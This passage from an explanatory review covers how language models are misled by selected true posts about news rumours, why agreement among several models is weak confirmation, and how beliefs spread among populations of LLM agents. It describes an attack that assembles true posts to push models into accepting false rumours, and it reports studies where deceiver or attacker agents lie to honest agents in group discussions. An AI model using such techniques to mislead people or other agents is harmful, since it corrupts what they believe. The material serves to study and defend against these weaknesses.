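Deleting the most persuasive post changed the verdict from TRUE to FALSE in 15.5% of the 223 feeds on average, compared with 4.8% for a random post. Before any deletion, the models had accepted an average of 59.5% of the feeds, so deleting the most persuasive post reversed about 26% of acceptances and deleting a random post reversed about 8%. In the other three quarters of acceptances, the verdict stayed TRUE without the most persuasive post, which suggests that it depended on several posts together.

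On average, the strongest post lowered *m* by 2.73 more than a random one did, equivalent to dividing the odds by a further 15. This difference ranged from 0.08 in the smallest DeepSeek model to 7.71 in the largest Qwen model. The same posts had no consistent effect when the researchers inserted them into ordinary reports about the same event, where belief rose by an average of only 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20).

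Hu and colleagues tested a detector that these results might suggest, which looks for feeds in which a few posts have unusually strong effects. It did not reliably distinguish misleading feeds from sound ones. The test used invented worlds where the researchers knew every fact, and so knew whether a feed's posts proved its conclusion. They measured how much belief pull varied among the posts in each feed and set an alarm threshold using short, plain fragments. When three models then read longer narratives, between 73% and 100% of the misleading feeds exceeded the threshold, but so did between 81% and 100% of the feeds whose posts proved their conclusion.

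Decisive evidence and a misleading hint can thus affect a model in much the same way. The researchers therefore propose a safeguard, the Grounded Monitor, which checks whether a post supports a claim rather than how strongly the post moves the model.

### Unsupported claims that may be true

In PHEME, "unverified" means that a rumour was unresolved when annotators labelled it, and some unverified rumours turn out to be true. The January paper nevertheless calls its targets fabrications and gives six examples, all marked false. One of them, from the Ottawa shooting, is the claim that the suspect was a Canadian convert to Islam. Later press accounts widely described the gunman, Michael Zehaf-Bibeau, that way. Four of the five runs accepted the claim, and the judge rejected it. If the press accounts are right, the paper counts four correct answers as deceptions and the judge's mistake as a success.

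The November paper prints the same six examples but replaces "false" with the label "rumour". It also redefines a successful attack as one in which a model accepts a claim that could be false even if every post were true. This avoids the Ottawa problem, but the standard is very strict. Most of what people reasonably believe from the news does not follow with certainty from what they have read. If seven accurate posts made a claim 95% likely and a model accepted it, the attack would still count as a success.

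The form of the question makes this worse, because the models had to answer true or false, with no option for a claim that was likely but unproven. According to the January paper, the question was whether the model believed the rumour, but according to the November paper, it was whether the feed supported it. A feed can support a claim without establishing it. One later experiment allowed the answer "uncertain", but it also added a warning about weak evidence, so the effect of the extra option alone can't be determined from its results.

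Local truth is also uncertain, because the checks depended on a language model. In a later analysis of the 158 distinct rumours, GPT-4.1-mini labelled at least one post in 6.3% of the feeds (about ten) as enough by itself to prove the rumour, if the post was accurate. If the labels are right, then in each of those feeds either the rumour was true or the post was false, so the feed did not support a false rumour using only true posts.

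These objections apply less to the deletion experiment, because all 37 of its rumours had some kind of refutation in the source record. The refutation was an explicit contradiction for 85 of the 223 feeds, a later correction for 100, and only an inference for 38. The finding that particular posts can push small models towards a false claim is therefore better supported than the claim that models accept false rumours about 74% of the time.

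### Compared with what?

An acceptance rate of 74% means little unless we know how often the models would have accepted the same rumours without the feed. The November paper partly answers this for three small models, which judged the 158 rumours both with and without a feed.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour only, judged from general knowledge | 5.8% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
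| Rumour only, with an empty space for evidence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Rumour and constructed feed | 57.2% | 60.3% | 89.0% |
| The same feed with fictional names | 57.2% | 59.1% | 87.8% |
| A feed regenerated from anonymised evidence, with real names restored | 34.6% | 36.5% | 64.8% |

Without the feeds, the models rejected most of the rumours, so the feeds clearly influence what the models accept. Familiar names have little effect, since swapping them in an otherwise fixed text changed the rates by little more than a percentage point. But when the researchers had the feeds written again from anonymised evidence, using the same settings, acceptance fell by 23 to 24 points, even with the real names put back. The model that supervised the writing rated the new feeds about as highly as the old ones. The headline rate therefore depends heavily on how a particular batch of feeds turned out,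 as well as on the models that read them.

The table has no results for ordinary news. A model might accept many rumours after reading any collection of posts about a siege, in which case the careful construction would add less than it appears to. The researchers could have tested this, because for each of the 158 rumours they built a control feed with the same number of non-rumour posts from the same event, in chronological order. They report how often their monitor raised an alarm on these feeds (4.4%), but not how often the models accepted the rumour after reading them.

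Across the six small models, the strength of belief after a full feed hardly distinguished attack feeds from ordinary reports. When one feed of each kind was picked at random, the attack feed produced the stronger belief 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This does not establish that ordinary news is about as persuasive as the attack, because the two kinds of feed also covered different claims. The attack feeds covered 37 targets, while 349 of the 464 ordinary feeds covered 251.

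For Charlie Hebdo, however, a much cruder version of the procedure led to acceptance in only 26.8% of runs, compared with 77.0% for the full version. Reaching the published rates therefore takes more than a handful of true posts aimed at a rumour, but this result doesn't show how ordinary reporting would compare.

### Does better reasoning make it worse?

*Lying with Truths* concludes that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable to being misled by true statements. A model that is good at connecting facts might also be good at inventing connections. If so, we should not expect better models to stop jumping to conclusions.

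The researchers told two seven-billion-parameter models to reason step by step before judging the Charlie Hebdo rumours. Acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% in Qwen2.5. In the DeepSeek model it rose to 81.7%, from 77.0% according to the January paper or 74.9% according to the November one. The main results also give 77.0% for the larger DeepSeek model, so that figure may have come from the wrong row. If the event had 35 targets, the gains amount to about 5 verdicts out of 175 for Qwen2.5 and, using the November figure, about 12 for DeepSeek. Neither paper gives a margin of error for these gains.

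The other evidence compares model families. The DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen that learned to reason from a larger model's output. They accepted more rumours than Qwen2.5 models of the same size, by 12.1 points at seven billion parameters and 4.9 points at 14 billion. These differences are larger and cover all six events. But the two families' training also differs in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

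Proprietary models show the opposite pattern. The full GPT-4.1 accepted fewer rumours than its smaller versions, and each new generation of Claude Haiku accepted fewer than the last. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that open-weight models lack extensive safety guardrails, but they don't test that explanation. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because larger and newer models differ in many ways. The November paper makes only the more cautious claim that asking for explicit reasoning did not prevent unsupported conclusions.

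Claude 4.5 Haiku, with an acceptance rate of 42.4%, is the clearest evidence that the weakness is not universal. It may be better at noticing when evidence falls short, or it may just be reluctant to answer "true". It reported lower confidence than most of the other models, with averages between 0.61 and 0.77 depending on the event. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often it accepts true claims after reading similar feeds. The November paper built feeds for 80 true claims, but it tested analysts' decisions on them only with four small open-weight models.

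Haiku, the newest of the 14 models, dates from October 2025, so the papers contain no results for any 2026 frontier model. The falling rates within the GPT and Claude families give some reason to expect current models to do better, but those results come from the smallest Claude models and an older GPT generation, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### Evidence from other researchers

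No independent group appears to have published a replication of the attack. The November paper does not count as one, because its main results are almost identical to the January results. Hu and colleagues published the January paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July and have released their data and code, so others could repeat the work.

Research on related problems supports the idea that checking statements one by one isn't enough. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a method for checking whether a long text agrees with its source. Because it accounts for how facts relate to one another, it outperformed existing fine-grained methods by over 8%.

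Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *MisleadQA*. They gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions, such as what the minimum wage in California was on a certain date. The models could also answer that they didn't have enough information. They received either a true passage about the wrong year, place or entity, such as the wage a year later, or a false passage that gave the same wrong answer for the right date. The researchers looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage.

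The true but inapplicable passage led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of these cases, and the false one did so in 75.4%. True statements can mislead a model even when it has the option to abstain and can already answer correctly, though less often than false statements do. This error is simpler than narrative overfitting because the model misapplies one fact rather than connecting several. When the researchers asked separately whether the true passage applied to the question, the models identified the mismatch only 62.4% of the time. When given that passage alone, they still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions where they had identified the mismatch.

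Wang and colleagues then added the correct passage. Errors from the inapplicable passage fell to 0.9%, while errors from the false one fell only to 21.0%. This is a small version of the test that improves the channel and holds the model fixed. It also shows why the simulated setting matters for the attack results. The analysts in that experiment received just the constructed feed, whereas an assistant on a live platform might also find corrections and competing accounts. MisleadQA suggests that the right correction could remove many errors caused by true statements if the search system finds it, but a correction may not exist, since there may be no reliable count of the hostages during a siege.

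## Why is agreement among several models weak confirmation?

A resident who doubts an assistant's answer about the water could ask four others. If all five answer that the supply is contaminated, she will probably feel surer. How much surer she should be depends on how often all five would give that answer if the water were safe, and they could easily agree for reasons unrelated to the water.

### The jury theorem

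The mathematical case for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions as competence and independence. Competence means that every member has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. Independence means that whether one member is right doesn't affect how likely another is to be right. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 as the group grows (keeping its size odd to avoid ties).

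With five judges, at least three must be right, which has the probability

10*p*³(1−*p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) + *p*⁵.

If each of five independent judges is right 70% of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%.

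Judges can fail to be independent even when they don't influence one another. A secret ballot prevents that influence among jurors, but a misleading witness can still lead them all to the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such factors common causes and describes Condorcet's conclusion, that huge groups become infallible, as untenable.

### Five judges who count as fewer than two

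A correlated error is a mistake that several judges make for a shared reason. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for survey samples that converts the correlation into an effective number of judges:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Here *n* is the actual number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. *r* is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average of *n* correlated judgements fluctuates as much as the average of *n*<sub>eff</sub> independent ones. Five judges with *r* = 0.5 therefore count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise *n*<sub>eff</sub> above 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

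Suppose that five models are each right 70% of the time, but that on half of all questions some shared cause gives them all the same answer. On the other half, their answers are independent. The correlation between models is then 0.5, and the majority is right 77% of the time, compared with 84% if the models were always independent. Unanimous agreement loses far more of its value. When all five agree, they are wrong 26% of the time, compared with 1.4% for five independent models. A single model is wrong 30% of the time, so agreement from the other four adds very little.

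### The vote on the rumours

The same reasoning applies to the vote in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where a rumour counted as accepted if at least three of a model's five runs accepted it. Proprietary models accepted about 74% of rumours in single runs. If each of the five runs accepted a rumour independently with that probability, a majority would accept about 89% of rumours. In fact, majorities accepted between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the model family.

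The likely explanation is that some feeds lead nearly every run to accept the rumour, while others lead only a minority to accept it. For example, if all five runs accepted the same 60% of rumours and two of the five accepted each of the rest, a single run would accept 76% on average, but a majority vote would accept only 60%.

This inference is rough because acceptance rates differ by rumour and by model. If models accepted rumours independently, each at its own rate, majorities would accept about 90% of rumours on average in the GPT and DeepSeek families, and about 75% in the Claude and Qwen families. No family's observed majority rate exceeds 75.0%. So the evidence of clustering is clear for GPT and DeepSeek but could be slight for one of the other two.

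Clustering made the vote accept fewer rumours than it would have with independent runs. If every acceptance counts as an error, a typical run was right only 26% of the time. A majority of five independent judges with that accuracy would be right 11% of the time. Making judges more independent without making them competent can therefore worsen the verdict.

### Agreement from shared evidence

The resident's five assistants could make the same mistake because they read the same posts, because their developers trained them on similar text, or because one assistant's answer reached the others. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, consulting another company's model may avoid the shared training, but if that model searches the same forum, it will still find the same posts.

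The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between the jury theorem's two conditions, independence and competence. Anyone who specifies enough of the shared circumstances to make the votes independent will almost inevitably include circumstances in which most voters go wrong. For example, once we know which posts the assistants read, one assistant's verdict may tell us nothing more about another's, so the verdicts are independent. But some sets of posts are misleading, and the assistants are usually wrong when they read those, so the competence condition fails.

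Suppose that on four topics out of five the public posts are a fair guide, and each assistant is right 80% of the time. On the fifth topic the posts mislead, and each assistant is right only 30% of the time. Every assistant is then right 70% of the time overall, and their errors have a correlation of just 0.19. A majority of five is right 79% of the time. Adding more assistants can't raise this above 81%, because the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on the misleading topic.

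### Agreement from shared training

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models from different developers make the same mistakes, using the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they had both answered wrongly.

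| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face after adjusting for other features. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

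However, random choice is a weak baseline. Some wrong options would tempt any reader, so even unrelated models would often pick them. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce agreement, since accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The figures show that models often agree when they are marked wrong, but not how much of that agreement comes from training.

Shared errors also distort the scores when one model grades another's work. In the same study, judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A developer who uses a second model to check an assistant's claim about the water faces this problem if both models associate strange smells and closed schools with contamination.

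*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one that 100 human annotators chose most often. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

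The majority verdict of the panel's nine models was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation where the models had the same individual weaknesses but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time, even after allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

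Models from different companies still made similar errors. Claude's and Gemini's errors were the most correlated of any pair, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven counted as 1.93 independent judges. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Many of the items are ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.67 independent ones. Ten human labels per item counted as 5.79 by the same formula, though that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. Kohli found similar results for the models on two other sets of language problems and on a task of choosing the better of two answers. None of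 these tasks involved judging news.

Models also give similar responses to requests that have no wrong answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%.

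Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how high two responses with different ideas would score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 70% to 72%. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 80%, the threshold they used for convergence. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

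Some of the effect survived this comparison, since pairs in the original study exceeded the threshold two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Neither team collected human responses, so the studies can't rule out that people favour rivers as well. The similar metaphors suggest that models can converge without having read the same posts, but they aren't evidence of shared factual errors.

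### Agreement from mutual influence

Agents that exchange messages can pass on errors that they would not have made alone. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each agent knew only what one character had seen, and the group had to work out where the object ended up. The agents exchanged testimony, held three rounds of discussion and voted. Each story also had a version in which an agent that had seen the final location tried to keep the others from finding it. In one-third of the stories, for example, this agent invented a later move.

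When every agent was honest, at least three of the other four agents chose the correct location in 72.5% of runs. With one deceiver, that fell to 14.2%. About half of the failures ended in a majority for the false location and half in no consensus. Each group ran on a single model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Grok groups did best without a deceiver and worst with one, so a group's performance when all its agents were honest did not predict its performance when one was deceptive.

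The deceiver was also an important witness, so its lie both added false evidence and removed true evidence. Persuasion alone therefore doesn't account for the whole 58-point drop. But the honest agents adopted the false testimony more readily than they had adopted the true testimony in the honest version, and they kept repeating it after the deceiver had left.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, tested whether agents could protect one another from a persistent false claim. Ten agents discussed a factual question, such as who wrote a particular novel, for 16 rounds. Up to three of them kept asserting the same wrong answer. After each round, the researchers asked each honest agent the question in an exchange hidden from the other agents.

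Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the wrong answer. With one attacker, the share rose to 44.8%, and with three, to 60.5%, averaged over six models and three sets of questions. Having more honest agents in the group gave little protection. On the same questions, a single attacker misled 45.6% of honest agents when it faced only one and 39.3% when it faced nine, a difference that was not statistically significant.

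The false claim had spread further than the discussions showed. With three attackers present, honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of the turns in which they had already seen the claim, but their public messages endorsed it in only 19.7%. They mostly ignored the claim or hedged. Agents that still gave the true answer in private contradicted the false one publicly in only 61.9% of their turns. Huang and colleagues contrast this behavior with studies of conformity, in which people tend to go along with a majority in public while keeping their own view in private.

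These private answers are only stated beliefs. The researchers had asked agents to draw on the discussion as well as their own knowledge, so an agent might have been reporting what it had heard. But the false answers persisted when the researchers asked agents for their own views instead.

Someone who read only the discussion would therefore underestimate how far the falsehood had spread. Anyone who later questioned the agents separately might get the same false answer from several of them and mistake this for independent confirmation, even though it all came from one speaker. The researchers had not warned the agents or told any of them to check claims, so the results describe ordinary discussion, not an organised debate with a fact-checker.

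### When a group does better

Before the agents in Yan and colleagues' honest groups exchanged testimony, no group had a correct majority, and more than three quarters of votes were "unknown". The groups eventually reached a success rate of 72.5% by combining different agents' observations. Adding observers who had seen nothing themselves led to fewer false majorities but no more correct ones. The resident would similarly learn more from one assistant that obtained the utility's test results than from four that reread the forum.

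Panels can also help when nobody knows which judge is best, since finding out requires an answer key. The nine judges in Kohli's main test were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel, at 72.0%, did better than a judge picked at random. It barely beat the best judge, at 71.8%, and on the two other sets of language problems the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six data sets.

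The evidence on debate among models is mixed. Huang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Du and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues in which debate improved the models' reasoning or factual accuracy. Yan and colleagues point to systematic comparisons in which debate had no consistent advantage over a single model with a good prompt. Whether debate helped depended on the task, the instructions, how much the agents interacted and how the system combined their answers.

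Agreement still carries some information when the judges are reasonably competent. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the others, so a split vote is a useful sign that a question needs checking. A unanimous vote is less useful when all the voters have read the same misleading feed. All five analysts endorsed the rumour that Merabet was the first victim, and the judge model agreed.

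## How do beliefs spread in a population of language-model agents?

When models answer in a public channel rather than voting once as a panel, later readers, human or machine, see their answers and form their own partly from them. Economists and sociologists worked out how a mistake can spread through such a population long before language models existed. Researchers are now testing these ideas on groups of agents, and some researchers also use the results to draw conclusions about people.

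### Information cascades

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how people can settle on a wrong answer without anyone lying or reasoning badly. In their models people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people decided, but not the evidence they had. An information cascade begins when the earlier decisions outweigh any private evidence the next person could have, so she makes the same choice whatever her evidence is.

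Suppose the town's residents test their tap water with strips that give the right answer 70% of the time. Each then posts only the word "contaminated" or "safe". Before any test, the water is equally likely to be contaminated or safe. It is actually safe, but the first two strips are wrong.

| Resident | Probability of contamination before her own test | Her strip | Probability afterwards | Her post |
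|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | Contaminated | 70% | Contaminated |
| Second | 70% | Contaminated | 84% | Contaminated |
| Third | 84% | Safe | 70% | Contaminated |
| Fourth | 84% | Safe | 70% | Contaminated |

The third resident is right to post "contaminated" even though her own strip reads "safe", because the first two strips read "contaminated". The fourth knows that the third would have posted "contaminated" whatever her strip read, so she learns nothing from the third post. Like the third resident, she has only the first two strips and her own to go on, and so does everyone after her. After 100 posts, every resident has posted "contaminated", although about 70 of the 100 strips read "safe".

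The first two strips are both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, the third resident starts afresh, so the forum has further chances to go wrong. Assuming that a resident with evenly balanced evidence posts her own result, the overall probability of a wrong cascade is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 15.5%.

It stays there whether 100 or 100,000 residents post. A clerk who collected and counted 100 strips would almost never be wrong. Every resident ran her own test and nobody copied a post, yet the forum holds only two tests' worth of evidence.

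In theory, cascades are also fragile. A careful reader of the unanimous forum never puts the probability of contamination above 84%. If the utility then publishes a laboratory test that is right 95% of the time and shows the water is safe, her estimate drops to 22%, and even a resident whose own strip shows contamination should now post "safe". This correction works only if readers remember how little evidence the crowd has. An agent that counts 100 posts as 100 tests will hardly change its estimate after the laboratory result.

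### Why clustering can help a rumour

In a cascade, everyone sees all the earlier choices, but most people hear mainly from their own contacts. Sociologists ask how many of those contacts it takes to convince someone. A simple contagion, like a cold, can spread through a single contact, while a complex contagion needs reinforcement from several. The term "complex contagion" comes from Damon Centola and Michael Macy's work in 2007.

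The number of contacts it takes to convince someone affects which networks spread a belief best. In a town where 1,000 residents live in a circle, each might talk to the two nearest neighbours on either side and believe a rumour once two contacts believe it. Two adjacent believers would then convince the next resident along, who talks to both. She and the nearer of the two would convince the resident after her, and so on round the circle. If everyone instead had four contacts chosen at random from the whole town, the chance that the first two believers shared a contact would be below 2%, so the rumour would nearly always stop with them. If one contact were enough to convince someone, the random network would spread the rumour faster than the circle, because its links reach distant parts of the town.

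In an online experiment published in 2010, Centola found that socially reinforced behaviours spread further among people on clustered networks than on random ones. Wan, Riedl and Lazer reported in 2025 that this advantage depends on people very rarely adopting something without reinforcement and very often adopting it with reinforcement.

### Thirty agents and tomorrow's weather

Most models of contagion assume a rule for how individuals adopt a belief. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured one instead. (This Banerjee is Tathagata, not the economist.) They told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that some number *k* of its ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. From the scores ℓ that the model gave the two words, they calculated the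 probability of adoption:

*p*(*k*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ℓ<sub>A</sub> − ℓ<sub>D</sub>)</sup>).

As *k* rose from 0 to 10, this probability stayed low at first, then climbed steeply and levelled off. The number of peers needed to reach 50% depended on the claim and on who the peers were. For a plausible temperature, it took 3 endorsements from experts or about 9 from unreliable peers. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the thresholds were 2.1 peers for a plausible claim, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one.

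The S-shape that Banerjee and Moghaddas take as characteristic of complex contagion is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Any reader whose log-odds rise steadily with the number of endorsements will produce the same shape. The resident who counted every brown-water report as independent, for example, had no threshold and gave each report the same weight, yet her estimates also trace an S.

The agent's threshold behaviour also came partly from its instructions. The standard system prompt described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless it is clearly false, which is close to describing a threshold. When the prompt described a sceptical, independent character instead, the agent never adopted any claim, however many peers endorsed it. With a credulous character, it adopted even implausible claims after a single endorsement.

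The population experiments placed 30 agents on a network and made some of them believers. The rest repeatedly decided whether to believe based on how many of their neighbours did. The experiments used claims near a tipping point, where runs with identical settings could end with almost all agents believing or only a few. On clustered networks the belief reached 67% of agents on average, compared with 43% on random networks with the same number of links. The gap was smaller for Mistral agents (83% and 65%) and for Qwen agents judging claims about commuting times (62% and 48%).

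The last experiment tested for hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Agents could now abandon a belief, except for some zealots who never would. The researchers raised the share of zealots from zero and then lowered it again. Implausible claims needed many zealots before the population came to believe them, but then everyone kept believing even after the last zealot had gone. The less plausible the claim, the wider the gap between the results as the share of zealots rose and as it fell.

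Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude from this that an established belief is harder to dislodge than to prevent, but they tested only whether the belief survives the loss of its support. Nobody in the simulation argued against the claim, no rival claim circulated, and the day whose temperature it predicted never arrived. When an agent was asked whether to abandon the belief, its only information was that all its neighbours still held it. The experiment supports the narrower finding that a consensus among such agents can sustain itself when nothing contradicts it. It also used only thirty agents and two small models, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

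### After the fabricator leaves

A second study from the same month, *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave the agents more information. It tested ten models on 540 false claims written for the study, each stating that an invented thing belongs to a category. In the main experiments, one fabricator promoted a claim to five honest agents over ten rounds. In each round, an honest agent searched a simulated web, read its neighbours' messages and consulted its private memory, then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. If it accepted the claim, it published a supporting article that others could find.

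Asked about the claims with no such exposure, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1%. By the tenth round they accepted far more.

| Model | Honest agents accepting the claim (average of three networks) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.4% |
| Llama, two sizes | 67.5–68.7% |
| Qwen3, four sizes | 85.0–94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1% |

This table is better evidence about current systems than the feeds of true posts that Hu and colleagues built, which were never tested on a 2026 frontier model. The newest models in the table resist more than the others but are far from immune. However, they had almost no evidence against the falsehoods they were shown. The researchers made sure that the background pages never mentioned the invented things, so every page about those things came from the fabricator or from an agent it had convinced. Believing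 the only available pages about a new product is a common way to learn about it, but believing claims the researchers classed as impossible is harder to excuse, and the Qwen models still accepted those 82.4% of the time.

Most models' final rates changed little whether the six agents could all talk to each other, were linked in a tree or were split into two communities. The shared web probably explains why the weather experiment turned out differently. Every agent could find the fabricator's article by searching, so the claim did not have to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

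To test whether acceptance persisted, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator after the fifth round but left its articles and the agents' memories in place. They ran this test on two eight-billion-parameter models. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility.

Even a perfect reasoner would not change her mind just because someone stopped posting, since that person has not taken anything back. Contradicting the claim is a harder test of whether the belief lasts. Without any defence, 84.4% of honest agents accepted the claim. Adding refutations to the simulated web after the fabricator had left reduced this to 57.1%, and sending every agent a correction reduced it to 27.8%. The beliefs were therefore much easier to change than the weather experiment might suggest, but even with the correction, more than a quarter of honest agents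 still held a claim that almost none would have accepted at the start.

Yu and colleagues cite a similar case from outside the laboratory. In a March 2026 investigation, paid services posted many promotional articles online for a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

Both experiments keep the claim fixed while belief in it spreads, but real reports change as people retell them. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite news articles 30 times in succession while playing characters such as a journalist or a religious leader. After every rewrite, another model checked whether the text still answered ten factual questions about the original. Averaged over the chain, versions by a "young parent" had lost 5.48 of the ten answers, while those by investigative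 journalists and medical experts had lost fewer than two. The paper calls an average loss above three "propaganda", but the score counts omitted facts the same as distorted ones, so an accurate one-sentence summary would also be labelled propaganda.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Populations can also converge when there is no correct answer. In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and each tries to choose the same word as its partner, guided by its memory of earlier rounds. Ashery and colleagues had language models play this game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; journal version 2025). Shared conventions emerged without anyone in charge, and a committed minority that stuck to an alternative could overturn them. A population could also come to favour one word even though its members had shown no preference individually. Testing the agents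 one at a time would have missed that bias, so it fits Leveson's idea of an emergent property.

In comparable laboratory games with people, a minority needs to make up about 25% of the group to change a convention. Estimates from real life vary much more. Some researchers propose 30% to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, while others report that 0.3% of a population has been enough to set off substantial linguistic or social change.

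These tipping points don't carry over directly to beliefs about the world. The purpose of the game is to match, so a player who picks the majority's word has succeeded. But a resident who agrees with her neighbours about the water gains nothing if they are wrong, so unlike the player, she has a reason to look for evidence.

### What happened on Moltbook

Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to watch agents on a public network. Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts, comment and vote. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of how agents behave on the site. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months.

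The agents on Moltbook behaved in some ways like a human crowd. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most attracted little, and a ten-hour-old post gained comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. But a discussion with ten times as many comments got only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

Such regularities show how agents distribute attention, but not whether they change one another's minds. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs of such change in the network's first weeks and found what they call "interaction without influence". The average content of posts soon stabilised, while individual posts remained diverse. Agents barely adapted to votes or to the agents they talked with. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents developed no shared view of which agents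 or posts mattered.

Moltbook provides the best evidence so far against assuming that agents that interact will converge in their beliefs. In the contagion experiments, researchers showed every agent the same claim and required it to judge whether the claim was true. Nobody did this on Moltbook, and most posts had no visible effect. Agents with their own instructions and interests may ignore most of what they read.

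However, the two kinds of study measure different things. Li and colleagues compared the meaning of posts, which shows what agents write about, but an agent could keep posting about gaming after accepting a false claim about tap water. In Huang and colleagues' discussions, honest agents gave a false answer in private far more often than they endorsed it in public, so public posts can understate how far a claim has spread. Questioning a sample of Moltbook agents about a claim before and after it circulated would be a better test of whether they came to believe it than any analysis of their posts.

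The number of independent participants on Moltbook is also uncertain. The site reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but De Marzo and colleagues observed only about 185,000 posting or commenting. The security firm Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people controlled the registered accounts, an average of 88 each, and that the site could not verify that an agent was acting autonomously. If 88 agents agree, they may be following one person's instructions. The number of agents active each week has also fallen, from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that.

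### Synthetic consensus

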